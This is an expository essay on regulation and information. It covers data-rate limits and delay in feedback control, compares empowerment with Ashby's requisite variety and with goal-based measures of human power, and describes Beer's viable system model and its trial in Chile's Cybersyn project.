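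Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, posed the question of how slow the feedback can become before no method of coding and control could stabilise the system. The answer is the data-rate theorem, which Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, state as a condition on the rate R, in bits per step:

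R > Σ log₂ |η|

Here the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues η. A system with eigenvalues 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.585 bits per step, and the stable eigenvalue, 0.5, adds nothing. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with more general results, and Nair and Evans with a version of the theorem for systems subject to noise.

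Consider a system with one component,

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

where x is the deviation and u is the controller's correction. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. The correction can move the interval but can't shrink it, and each step doubles its width. One bit tells the controller which half of the interval contains x, so it halves the width, and the next step doubles it again. At one bit per step the controller never gets any closer to the target. After ten steps, the width depends on the rate as follows:

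| Bits per step | Width after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 (one and two alternately) | 1/32 |
| 2 | 1/1,024 |

If a disturbance of size at most B is also added at every step, one bit per step lets the largest possible deviation grow by B each time, without limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the deviation grows by a factor a and the channel offers a fixed number of symbols at each step, the smallest number that works is one more than the whole-number part of a. For a factor of 2, the controller needs three symbols, or about 1.58 bits, and the largest deviation then settles at 3B. Four symbols reduce it to 2B, and even a perfect sensor can't bring it below B.

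One bit per step is enough to keep the deviation bounded for any growth factor a below 2, but the bound rises steeply as a approaches 2. With the best one-bit scheme, the deviation stays within B/(1 − a/2), which is 4B for a = 1.5, 20B for a = 1.9 and 200B for a = 1.99. A regulator can therefore satisfy the theorem and still allow errors too large for any practical purpose.

These figures hold if no disturbance exceeds B. If very large disturbances occasionally occur, a controller with a fixed measuring range will eventually lose track of the system. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor occasionally use a bit to report whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller stops correcting and searches wider and wider intervals until it finds the deviation again.

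### A thousand times faster

If each step of the doubling system takes one second, the controller needs more than one bit per second, so a channel that carries two bits per second is enough. If each step takes one millisecond, the controller needs more than 1,000 bits per second. With the same channel, the uncertainty doubles 1,000 times in a second, while the two bits that arrive can divide it only by four.

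The time available for a response shrinks in proportion to the system's doubling time. If a variable x starts at 0.001 and damage begins at 1, ten doublings are enough. That takes ten seconds if x doubles every second, and ten milliseconds if it doubles every millisecond.

The required rate rises because the deviation grows faster in real time, not because somebody measures it more often. If an engineer measures the slow system every millisecond, its deviation, which doubles every second, grows by a factor of about 1.0007 between measurements. The minimum rate is then 0.001 bits per measurement, which is still one bit per second. A stable system has a minimum rate of zero, however fast it runs. A trading program that makes a million harmless trades an hour may therefore need less supervision than a slow process whose errors compound.

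### What delay does

A channel can carry plenty of bits and deliver them late. For a constant delay, this doesn't change the minimum rate for stability: Kostina and colleagues extend their result to that case. But while the controller waits, each disturbance has time to grow. Suppose the controller has a perfect sensor whose readings arrive d steps late, and disturbances are again at most B. The largest possible deviation is B(1 + a + a² + … + a^d), which gives these values:

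| Delay, in steps | Deviation halves each step (a = 0.5) | Deviation persists (a = 1) | Deviation doubles (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1B | 1B | 1B |
| 1 | 1.5B | 2B | 3B |
| 3 | 1.9B | 4B | 15B |
| 10 | 2.0B | 11B | 2,047B |

A higher data rate cannot lower any figure in this table, because the sensor is already perfect. If the doubling system takes a step every millisecond, a one-second delay lasts 1,000 steps. The deviation could then reach about 2^1001 times B, and the system would be far beyond recovery before the first correction arrived.

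Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, separate the effects of delay and data rate in a model of a mountain biker. In their model a deviation persists until the rider corrects it, and the worst-case error is

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

Here R is the number of bits per step and T is the delay in steps, after subtracting any advance warning. Raising R from one bit to five reduces the second term from 1 to about 0.03. A delay of three steps adds 3 to the error at either rate. If the rider sees a bend early enough, T falls to zero or below and the delay adds no error.

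Tests with a steering wheel and a computer screen are consistent with this. *WheelCon* (2018), which describes the equipment, reports that players' errors rose linearly with the delay before the wheel took effect. Performance improved as the data rate increased from one bit, and was best at around five.

Advance warning also explains why Conant and Ashby rated feedforward above feedback. They write that when ice-cold air blows past a cow, a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the skin has already detected the cold. The biker has warning of bends but not of bumps. Nakahira and colleagues found that when players faced both, their errors were close to the sum of the errors from each alone, with a moderate correlation of 0.57. They infer that a slow, accurate layer of control handles the bends and a fast, crude one handles the bumps. In this way,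 a regulator made entirely of slow or inaccurate parts can perform better than any one of those parts could.

Noise makes delay more harmful. Shannon's methods for approaching a channel's capacity generally use long blocks of symbols, and the receiver has to wait for a block to end before decoding it. During that wait, the error in an unstable system keeps growing. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the channel's ordinary capacity must be at least log₂ of the growth factor, but that this alone does not guarantee good control. The chance that the receiver is still wrong about an old symbol must also fall fast enough over time to outpace the growth of the resulting error. Over a wire that garbles one symbol in a hundred at random, even the best controller of an unstable system will occasionally allow very large deviations, and their probability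 falls only slowly as their size increases.

### From a controlled machine to a society

An epidemic resembles the doubling system. If cases double every three days and reports reach the health ministry a week late, there are about five times as many cases as the latest report shows. Faster reporting may therefore matter more than more detailed reporting, and anything that slows the doubling reduces the need for both. But the theorems themselves do not apply, because an epidemic breaks their assumptions.

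One assumption is that the controller knows how the system behaves. In the worked example, it knows the growth factor is exactly 2. If the factor could be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, a controller that knows x is 10 can predict only that x will be between 18 and 22 before its correction, so uncertainty appears even after a perfect measurement. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) finds that the required data rate then depends on the range of possible factors as well as the instability. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) describes a controller that still copes with unpredictable growth, using a finite number of bits and a strategy that changes over time. In an epidemic, though, people stay at home when they hear bad news, so the ministry's own announcements change the growth factor.

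Growth that depends on the size of the outbreak also makes the system nonlinear. For linear systems, similar methods and a single formula cover several kinds of stability. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that for nonlinear systems, returning to one point, staying within a region and recovering from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. A rate high enough to contain a small outbreak may be too low to contain a large one.

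The theorems also describe one controlled system with one controller. A country has many connected outbreaks, and hospitals, employers, schools and families all respond to them, each with partial information. Much of this response never passes through the ministry, so measuring only the ministry's channel could understate what the society can do. It could also overstate it, since separate responses can work against each other.

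Finally, the controller in the equations has a fixed target of x = 0. A ministry may have to limit deaths, keep schools open and protect small businesses at once, and the public might change its mind about how much each matters. Until somebody settles what counts as a deviation, nobody can estimate its growth factor or calculate a minimum rate to compare with the ministry's reports. These results can help researchers decide what to measure when they ask whether institutions are too slow for the systems they regulate, but they don't establish that institutions are too slow.

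## Empowerment and requisite variety compared

Under Ashby's law, the amount of information about disturbances that reaches a regulator's responses limits how well it can regulate. Empowerment, a measure used in research on artificial agents, is the capacity of a different channel, which runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005.

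Empowerment and requisite variety are both measured in bits, and both tend to rise with the number of things an agent can do. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes that empowerment combines control over outcomes with a variety of achievable outcomes, and relates this combination to Ashby's law. But an agent with plenty of empowerment can still regulate badly, and all outcomes can stay within their limits even when the agent has no empowerment.

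### Influence an agent could have

Let A be a sequence of actions that an agent chooses in advance, and S the state it observes once the sequence is over. Empowerment is

max I(A;S)

where the maximum runs over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later observations.

In *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment measures an agent's potential influence, whether or not the agent ever uses it. They open with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is zero when none of the agent's actions makes a difference that the agent can perceive, which they treat as equivalent to the agent's death.

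If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a floor of square tiles can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It has 25 two-step plans, but in the middle of the floor they lead to only 13 different tiles, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. In a corner they lead to six tiles, and its empowerment is 2.6 bits.

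### Why the measure takes a maximum

Empowerment is calculated using the action probabilities that maximize mutual information, because assuming that the agent picks all its actions equally often can understate its influence. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the hundredth leads to another. If the agent picks them equally often, it reaches the second state only 1% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose either state whenever it likes. The maximum occurs when the hundredth action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest. This gives one bit, the right figure for a choice between two states.

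The error can grow as plans get longer. In a second example by Jung and colleagues, an agent with two actions can keep its options open or enter a state it can never leave. Most of its 32 five-step plans end in that state. If the agent picks all plans equally often, its effective number of choices falls from 2 for a single step to 1.14 for five steps. The maximum stays at 2 because some plans still avoid that state.

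Taking the maximum is a drawback for studying regulation because it ignores how the agent habitually behaves. The agency that only ever sends warning letters could have as much empowerment as it would if it used all twenty of its legal powers. In the terms of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, empowerment is closer to intrinsic than to effective variety.

### Empowerment in Ashby's table

In the table where the outcome is (d + r) mod 4, consider a regulator with responses 0 and 1. If it knows the disturbance is 2, it can produce outcome 2 by playing 0 and outcome 3 by playing 1. It can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is one bit. Its empowerment is also one bit for each of the other three disturbances.

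If the four disturbances are equally likely and the regulator does not know which has occurred, response 0 leads to each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time, and so does response 1. Someone who sees only the outcome cannot tell which response the regulator used, so the regulator's empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues give the general result that knowing more about the state of the world before acting can raise an agent's average empowerment but never lower it.

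A sensor that can only distinguish disturbances 0 and 1 from disturbances 2 and 3 gives an intermediate value. If the disturbance is 0 or 1, response 0 leads to outcome 0 or 1, and response 1 leads to outcome 1 or 2. Half the time the outcome is 1, which either response could have produced, so the regulator's empowerment is half a bit. The table below compares empowerment with the lowest outcome entropy any rule can reach.

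| Responses | What the regulator knows | Empowerment (bits) | Lowest H(E) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | nothing | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | the pair | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | the disturbance | 1 | 1 |
| all four | nothing | 0 | 2 |
| all four | the pair | 1 | 1 |
| all four | the disturbance | 2 | 0 |

The two figures add up to 2 bits in every line, so each extra bit of empowerment goes with one bit less uncertainty in the outcome. They agree in this way because no outcome repeats in any row or column of the table, a regularity that few real problems have. When the regulator knows the disturbance, its empowerment depends on how many different outcomes appear in one row, while the limit in Ashby's law depends on how often an outcome repeats within a column.

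The school with two emergency responses is an example of an irregular table. In a kitchen fire, the head teacher can produce either "safe" or "harmed", and so has one bit of empowerment, but one of those two outcomes is that children get hurt. Suppose the school replaced both responses with a single one that kept everyone safe in all five emergencies. The head's empowerment over safety would fall to zero, but the school would be easier to protect because nobody would have to identify the danger first.

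The timing of information also matters. Suppose the regulator that can play 0 or 1 learns the disturbance only after it has acted. If the observed state S includes both this late report and the outcome, together they reveal which response the regulator played, so its empowerment is one bit. But the report came too late to guide the response, so the outcomes vary as much as they would without regulation. Similarly, an inquiry after a disaster can establish what difference an official's decision made, but it comes too late to help the official make that decision.

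### Good outcomes without influence, and influence without good outcomes

Suppose a cellar has walls so thick that its temperature stays within acceptable limits in all weather. It also has a heater, which is too weak to change the thermometer reading. The heater's controller has zero empowerment over the temperature, yet the temperature stays within the limits because the walls buffer it against the weather. The lack of empowerment is still a weakness, because an owner who later wants the cellar warmer cannot make it so.

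For the opposite case, suppose a thermostat has lost its connection to the heater, but its screen can still show any of 32 messages. If the observed state includes the screen, the thermostat has 32 distinguishable actions and 5 bits of empowerment. None of the messages affects the room's temperature, which still varies with the weather. If the observed state includes only the temperature, the thermostat has zero empowerment.

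A regulator can also be strong on both measures. In the modular table, a regulator that has all four responses and sees each disturbance has 2 bits of empowerment and can hold the outcome at 0 indefinitely. Its record shows the same outcome every day, like the cellar's, although the regulator could have produced three others. Past outcomes alone therefore can't show whether an institution has influence, because an analyst would have to know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

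Ashby pointed out that such a regulator gives control to whoever sets its target. Empowerment measures how much control that person has. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) describes control as transmitting a message from the target-setter to the essential variable and nothing from the disturbance. An owner who can set the target at 0, 1, 2 or 3 has 2 bits of empowerment. Similarly, a minister has a real choice of inflation targets only if a central bank can hold inflation near whichever one the minister chooses.

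Regulation and empowerment use mutual information in opposite ways. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) describes a regulator's job as minimising the mutual information between what it protects and the environment. Empowerment uses mutual information to measure how much variety the agent could put into the outcomes.

Regulation also needs a good channel from the disturbance to the regulator. The limit on the orders that Ashby's general can dictate caps his empowerment over his own troops, but this limit does not reflect how much he knows about the enemy. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) works through the intelligence side of the exercise and predicts the demise of the general's army, because the enemy's manoeuvres amount to about ten million bits a day, some 17 times what his signallers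 can report to him. The prediction holds only if different manoeuvres need different orders.

Csaky (2026) proves in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment* that an agent can identify every hidden fact about its environment and still have no empowerment, like a forecaster with no power to act. An agent can also have any amount of empowerment while learning nothing about the hidden facts, as when a robot can work a light switch but can't tell whether a latch is open.

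Csaky also shows that influence and evidence can compete. If an agent and its surroundings can interact only through one interface that carries at most b bits, the information its actions send outward plus the information its observations contribute to its actions cannot exceed b bits. Suppose a small office can exchange 10 bits an hour with the outside world. If 8 of them carry the influence of its instructions, at most 2 can carry reports that change what it does. A second line for reports would remove the conflict.

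### From influence to attaining goals

Neither of the thermostat's two figures, 5 bits or zero, depends on what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, raise this objection to empowerment as a measure of human power. They want AI systems to preserve people's power, which they define by the goals a person could attain.

A goal, in their account, is a set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. For each possible goal g they ask how likely the person would be to achieve it if the person pursued it. They reduce this probability for delay and call the result C(g). If each step of waiting reduces the value by a tenth, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Individual power is then

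I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. A person who could attain any one of k goals at once and for certain has a power of log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions they think a measure of power should meet. One condition is that a person with two certain options has more power than a person with two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. With their suggested value of 2, two certain goals give one bit of power, and four goals that each succeed half the time give none. An exponent of 1 would give one bit in both cases.

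C(g) also depends on a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer somebody who sometimes picks the wrong one. As the menu grows, the person becomes less likely to pick the intended item, and beyond some length, adding an option reduces their power. For one level of accuracy, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a best menu of about 19 options. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could, because the empowerment calculation leaves out mistakes.

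### A chain of bounds

How much does empowerment reveal about power in this sense? Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two through a third quantity. They treat the person's goal as a random variable G that an observer doesn't know, and write ξ for the whole sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information I(G;ξ), or how much the observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

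B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate B, a lower bound, from individual power, and it rises as individual power rises. I(A→ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the states. It measures how much the actions affect what happens next and excludes the effect of events on later actions. Because the person can watch the states and react, they use a version of empowerment whose maximum also covers plans that respond to events.

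Suppose, for example, that a person wants a light on or off with equal probability, and a faulty switch does the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time. The person attains each goal 90% of the time. With an exponent of 1, their individual power is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits.

- An observer who sees the light can guess that its final state was the goal, and will be right 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain somebody with a given error rate can be. Here at most 0.469 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the goal revelation is at least 0.531 bits. This is the floor B.
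- The goal can affect the light only through the person's actions, so the light can't reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit.
- The person's actual behaviour is one of the possibilities over which empowerment takes its maximum, so empowerment is at least as large as what the actions transmit.

For this switch, all four quantities in the chain equal 0.531 bits. Individual power is 0.85 bits, which is larger than empowerment. The theorem shows only that the floor B cannot exceed empowerment, so the chain does not directly give an upper limit on individual power.

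The chain implies that a person who can reliably attain many goals has at least a certain amount of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give counterexamples to the reverse. In one, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. An assistant can either unlock the rooms or activate a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position.

| Assistant's choice | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining the goal |
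|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the board | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock the rooms | 3.7 | 2 | 1 |

With the board active, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms unlocked, there are 13 histories, because the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore activate the board and leave every room locked. The gap grows without limit as the assistant adds switches and time steps. Like the disconnected thermostat's screen, the board increases empowerment without improving regulation.

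In another counterexample, the observer can identify the person's goal, but the person never attains it. Suppose there are two goals, and pursuing either one succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the controls, so that pursuing each goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal just as often, so revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of success falls from 90% to zero, and the floor B falls from 0.531 bits to zero. An agency that sent every applicant the wrong permit by a fixed rule would have the same defect.

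Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations, because designed examples don't show how often the measures disagree in other settings. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Any of the five outcomes could be the goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it. The quantities followed the order the proof requires in all 50,000 states. Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, mean revelation 0.497 bits and the mean floor 0.274 bits.

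Empowerment and revelation picked out the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imply when they compare it to a coin toss. The state with the most revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement between the rankings fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The design of the simulations also favoured agreement, because every outcome was a goal and nobody swapped the controls. The results suggest that empowerment is a fair guide where most of what a person can change matters to them. An institution with many internal procedures may be far from meeting that condition.

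The theorem covers one person with one goal at a time, over a fixed period, in a world where everyone can see the full state. The floor B also requires mutually exclusive goals. The paper discloses that the language model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under one author's direction. The main proofs are short enough for a reader to check, and the simulation code is public.

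### Whose actions, which states, which goals

To apply any of these measures to an institution, an analyst has to supply things that the mathematics takes as given.

| | Requisite variety | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | responses the regulator will use | every action available | actions the person or group would take for each goal |
| States | outcomes of the essential variables | whatever the agent can observe later | states that decide whether each goal is met |
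| Goals | one set of acceptable outcomes | none | a list of possible goals |
| Disturbances | a full list, and how much the regulator learns about them | part of the channel's noise, unless the agent knows them | part of the chance of success |

The first decision is whose actions to count. Suppose two officials must both turn a key to open a safe. Each has one bit of empowerment over the safe if the other turns the key, and none if the other refuses. Together they have one bit, but adding their separate figures could give zero or two. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's collective power by the goals its members can attain together. This definition would handle the safe, but it requires a model of how well the members cooperate and leaves open whether a whole society acts as a single agent.

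The choice of states can change the answer even more. A food inspectorate might be able to give a restaurant any of 16 ratings and either close it or leave it open. If the observed state includes the inspectorate's own files, all 32 combinations are distinguishable, and the inspectorate has 5 bits of empowerment for each restaurant. If the state is only whether customers fall ill, the inspectorate has at most one bit, and less if closing a restaurant sends its customers to a worse one. Both figures are correct for the states they use, but only the illness figure is relevant to regulation.

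An analyst must also choose a scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* argues that Ashby's law needs a version that distinguishes scales, because information always concerns events of a particular size. The inspectorate may be able to control what happens at each of a thousand restaurants and still have little effect on the national rate of food poisoning if most cases start in home kitchens. Its thousand local choices add up to many bits, but that total does not measure its influence on the national rate.

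Empowerment also depends on the time horizon chosen for measuring it. The number of possible action sequences grows rapidly with their length, so an institution's empowerment can be far larger over a year than over a day. If a dangerous product spreads within a day, the inspectorate can regulate it only through actions it can complete that day. A yearly figure would include prosecutions and new rules that arrive after the harm.

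The inspectorate has its own target, while the public has many possible goals, such as cheap food, safe food and restaurants that stay open late. If citizens can express all of these only through a yes-or-no referendum, each vote conveys at most one bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point with an example in which a person could have any of a hundred goals but show only two observable behaviours. An observer can learn at most one bit about which goal the person has, however reliably the person acts.

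They also offer a floor on goal revelation that somebody could estimate from an organisation's records, and it allows goals to overlap. It requires two averages. One is how often people get what they seek. The other is how many of the listed goals a typical case satisfies, whether or not the person sought them. Suppose a benefits office handles ten kinds of request, applicants receive what they asked for 80% of the time, and a typical decision would have satisfied two of the ten requests. A decision would then match a randomly chosen request 20% of the time. The floor is

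0.8 log₂ (0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits

out of a possible 3.3 bits. If applicants got what they asked for only 20% of the time, no better than chance, the floor would be zero.

A positive floor can also come from systematic failure. If the office always refused what each applicant requested, but still satisfied two of the other requests, the formula would give about 0.3 bits. An auditor therefore also has to check that the success rate is above chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the figure for monitoring but warn against rewarding a system for raising it, because the reward would corrupt the measurement. The records must also include what people wanted, but an office may write down only the requests that its forms allow.

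All three measures start from a fixed list of actions. A thermostat's list stays the same until somebody rebuilds it, but a legislature can give an inspectorate new powers, and the inspectorate can reorganise its own staff, so a count of its actions made this year may be out of date next year. None of these formulas addresses how an organisation should divide the work of regulation among its parts, or when it should change that division.

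## Beer's viable system model and its trial in Chile

Stafford Beer's viable system model divides regulation in an organisation among five functions. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) dates the idea to 1947, when he became an army psychologist in charge of 180 soldiers who could not read or write. They could not do simple sums on paper, but they could immediately state the winnings on a complicated bet, and the way the unit worked as a whole astonished visitors. Beer began to look for patterns common to individuals, groups and whole organisations. He continued the search in the steel industry and set out the model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), using the human nervous system as his guide.

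### Balancing unequal varieties

Suppose a state-owned textile company has a head office and three mills. Its customers, suppliers and competitors can present more situations than the mills can distinguish, and the mills can get into more states than the head office can follow. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, expresses this as an inequality:

V(environment) > V(operations) > V(management)

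Raúl Espejo was operations director of Project Cybersyn, the Chilean project in which Beer tried out his model.

Beer concluded from Ashby's law that a manager can close such a gap by attenuation or amplification. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches the manager. The company might sell forty standard fabrics instead of weaving whatever a customer asks for, and the head office might read weekly totals instead of every loom's log. Amplification increases the variety of the manager's responses. If the head office authorises supervisors to order repairs, that one decision can lead to a different response for each fault.

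Not every order amplifies variety. Beer contrasts a map reference, which is short but picks out one place among thousands, with an instruction to cut all costs by 10 per cent, which is the same for every department whatever its problems.

Most variety never has to reach a manager. For example, a weaver mends a broken thread, and two mills lend each other spare parts. Espejo calls the remainder residual variety, and argues that a good design leaves as much variety as possible to people who can handle it among themselves.

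Beer was quicker than Ashby to conclude that a regulator has too little variety. He wrote that monetary controls lack the variety to regulate an economy and that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime. His paper does not show that different disturbances in these cases need different responses.

Beer and Ashby also disagreed about what the law measures. Ashby applied it to channels of information and doubted that it was useful to compare a manager's total variety with an operation's. Beer answered with an example from psychiatry, Ashby's profession. Psychiatrists, he argued, have many names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so a finer diagnosis does not help them manage the illness. The example supports Beer's view that plentiful information can't make up for missing responses, but it doesn't show that a handful of treatments is too few, because one treatment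 may work for many illnesses.

### Five functions in one company

Beer numbered his five functions as Systems 1 to 5. System 1 consists of the operations that produce what the organisation exists to produce. In the textile company, these are the three mills, each with its own manager, suppliers and customers. Beer wanted the mills to run themselves, within limits that keep the whole company stable.

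System 2 coordinates the mills so that they don't disrupt one another, but it doesn't give them new goals. Without it, all three might order double when dye runs short, end up with too much, and then all stop ordering at once. A shared purchasing schedule would damp these swings.

System 3 controls the company as a whole from day to day. The director of operations divides cotton, money and staff among the mills and decides what each must deliver in return. Because the mills write their own reports, the director also needs an independent way to check them, such as a surprise stock count. Beer treated this audit as a separate channel, usually called System 3*.

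System 4 studies the organization's environment and how it may change. In the textile company, it would be a development department that follows synthetic fibres, new looms and changes in fashion. System 5 decides what kind of company it is and settles disputes between the director, who wants to keep today's mills running, and the development department, which may want to close one.

An organisation can fail because one of these functions is missing. Without coordination, the mills may fight over resources. If nobody does the work of System 4, the chief executive tends to slip back into running operations, especially if that was their previous job. Beer compares such a company to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

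### Recursion and alarms

Each mill also has workshops to run, schedules to coordinate and a future to plan for, so it needs the same five functions. Beer called this recursion. According to his recursive system theorem, any viable system "contains, and is contained in, a viable system". The mill is inside the company, the company inside an industry, and the industry inside a national economy.

Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes how Beer's team in Chile applied the model at two levels: the single state enterprise and CORFO, the state development agency that supervised the nationalised industries.

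| Function | State enterprise | CORFO |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | individual plants | committees for each industrial sector |
| System 2 | channel that carries production figures | telex network and data centre |
| System 3 | director of operations | general management |
| System 4 | development department | operations room and economic simulator |
| System 5 | the government's appointed manager | senior management |

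Both columns describe a design, but Medina stresses that the enterprises did not work this way and that most had no department for development and planning.

Filters such as weekly totals can hide an emergency. Beer therefore included alarms, which he called algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In the general model, an alarm can go directly from operations to the top level, much as pain interrupts whatever a person is thinking about.

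In the Chilean design, alarms normally rose one level at a time. If a figure left its normal range, the system first alerted only the manager of the enterprise, who had a fixed period to deal with the problem in any way he chose. If the figure was still abnormal at the end of that period, the alarm went to the sector committee, and after that to CORFO.

The length of this period determines how much independence the enterprise has. Suppose the textile company has twenty alarms a month and clears ten of them within a day and sixteen within three days. A one-day limit sends ten cases to the committee, and a three-day limit sends four. But under the longer limit, a serious fault can do damage for two more days. Beer called the choice of these periods "designing freedom".

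### Four principles of organisation

Beer set out four principles for balancing variety in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). In plain words, they are:

1. The varieties of management, operations and environment tend to become equal. Designers should arrange for this to happen with the least cost and the least harm to people.
2. Each channel between them must be able to carry more relevant information in a given time than its source generates in that time.
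3. Where information crosses a boundary, whatever translates it must have at least as much variety as the channel.
4. The first three principles must hold continuously, without gaps or delays.

According to the first principle, the varieties balance even if nobody plans for it. Customers whose orders the mills can't handle go elsewhere, and managers with too many reports stop reading some of them. A designer can only choose a less harmful way to reach the balance.

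A numerical example illustrates the principle about channel capacity. Suppose each of the three mills has five indicators, such as output and cotton stocks, and records each one every hour as normal, low, high or missing. If the four states are equally likely and the indicators vary independently, each reading carries 2 bits, and the fifteen readings together carry 30 bits an hour. If the channel to the head office can carry only 24 bits an hour, the backlog grows by 6 bits every hour until somebody discards information.

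On a quiet day, the same mills generate much less information. If each reading is normal 97% of the time and is in each of the other three states 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the fifteen readings total 3.6 bits an hour. The channel has more than six times the capacity it needs for this. A head office that chose its channel on quiet days would find it too small in a crisis, when the readings become hard to predict.

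Beer counts only information that bears on the choice of a response. If "low" and "missing" always require the same response, a telephone call to the mill, the mills can report them as one state. Each reading then carries 1.5 bits even in the crisis, and the total of 22.5 bits an hour fits the channel. This attenuation doesn't weaken regulation, but somebody has to know which differences don't affect the response.

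The principle about boundaries applies to the clerk who fills in the mill's report. If the form offers only "normal" and "not normal", the fifteen readings can carry at most 15 bits an hour, and the rest of the channel's capacity is unused. A manager who can issue only two kinds of order limits communication in the other direction in the same way.

The fourth principle also rules out delay. If the mills send all their readings at five in the afternoon, the head office learns eight hours late of a fault that occurred at nine in the morning. Every real channel has some delay, so in practice the principle requires delays to be short compared with the time a fault takes to do serious harm.

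### Building Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970 and set out to build socialism by democratic means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. It appointed managers, called interventors, to run the nationalised firms, and shared the posts among the governing parties, sometimes with little regard for ability. In some factories, workers refused to listen to managers from other parties.

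Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO who knew Beer's books, wrote to him in July 1971 to ask for help. Beer arrived that November and explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. Beer had reserved System 5 for the president, but when he reached it in his explanation, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

The government could spare the project time on only one mainframe computer. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from Medina's later book, reports that the national telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage. A telex machine sends typed messages over telephone or similar lines. The team placed machines in state enterprises across the country and connected them to Santiago, where staff fed the figures into the computer.

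Engineers visited the factories and chose about five indicators for each. They also recorded the proportion of workers absent each day, as a measure of "social unease". A program called Cyberstride compared each new figure with its normal range and with earlier figures. It estimated whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or drop, or the start of a steady or accelerating trend, and it revised the estimate as more figures arrived. Suppose a mill's daily output is 100, 101, 99 and then 88 rolls of cloth. If the next figure is 100, the drop was probably an anomaly. If the next figure is 88 again, output has probably fallen to a new level, and if it is 76, output may be in steady decline.

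Such a filter greatly reduces the number of figures managers have to check. If a hundred factories each report five indicators a day, they produce 500 figures. If 5% are abnormal, managers need to look at only 25. But the filter can't report anything the engineers did not choose to measure, and a factory where workers ignore their manager for political reasons might look normal until its output fell.

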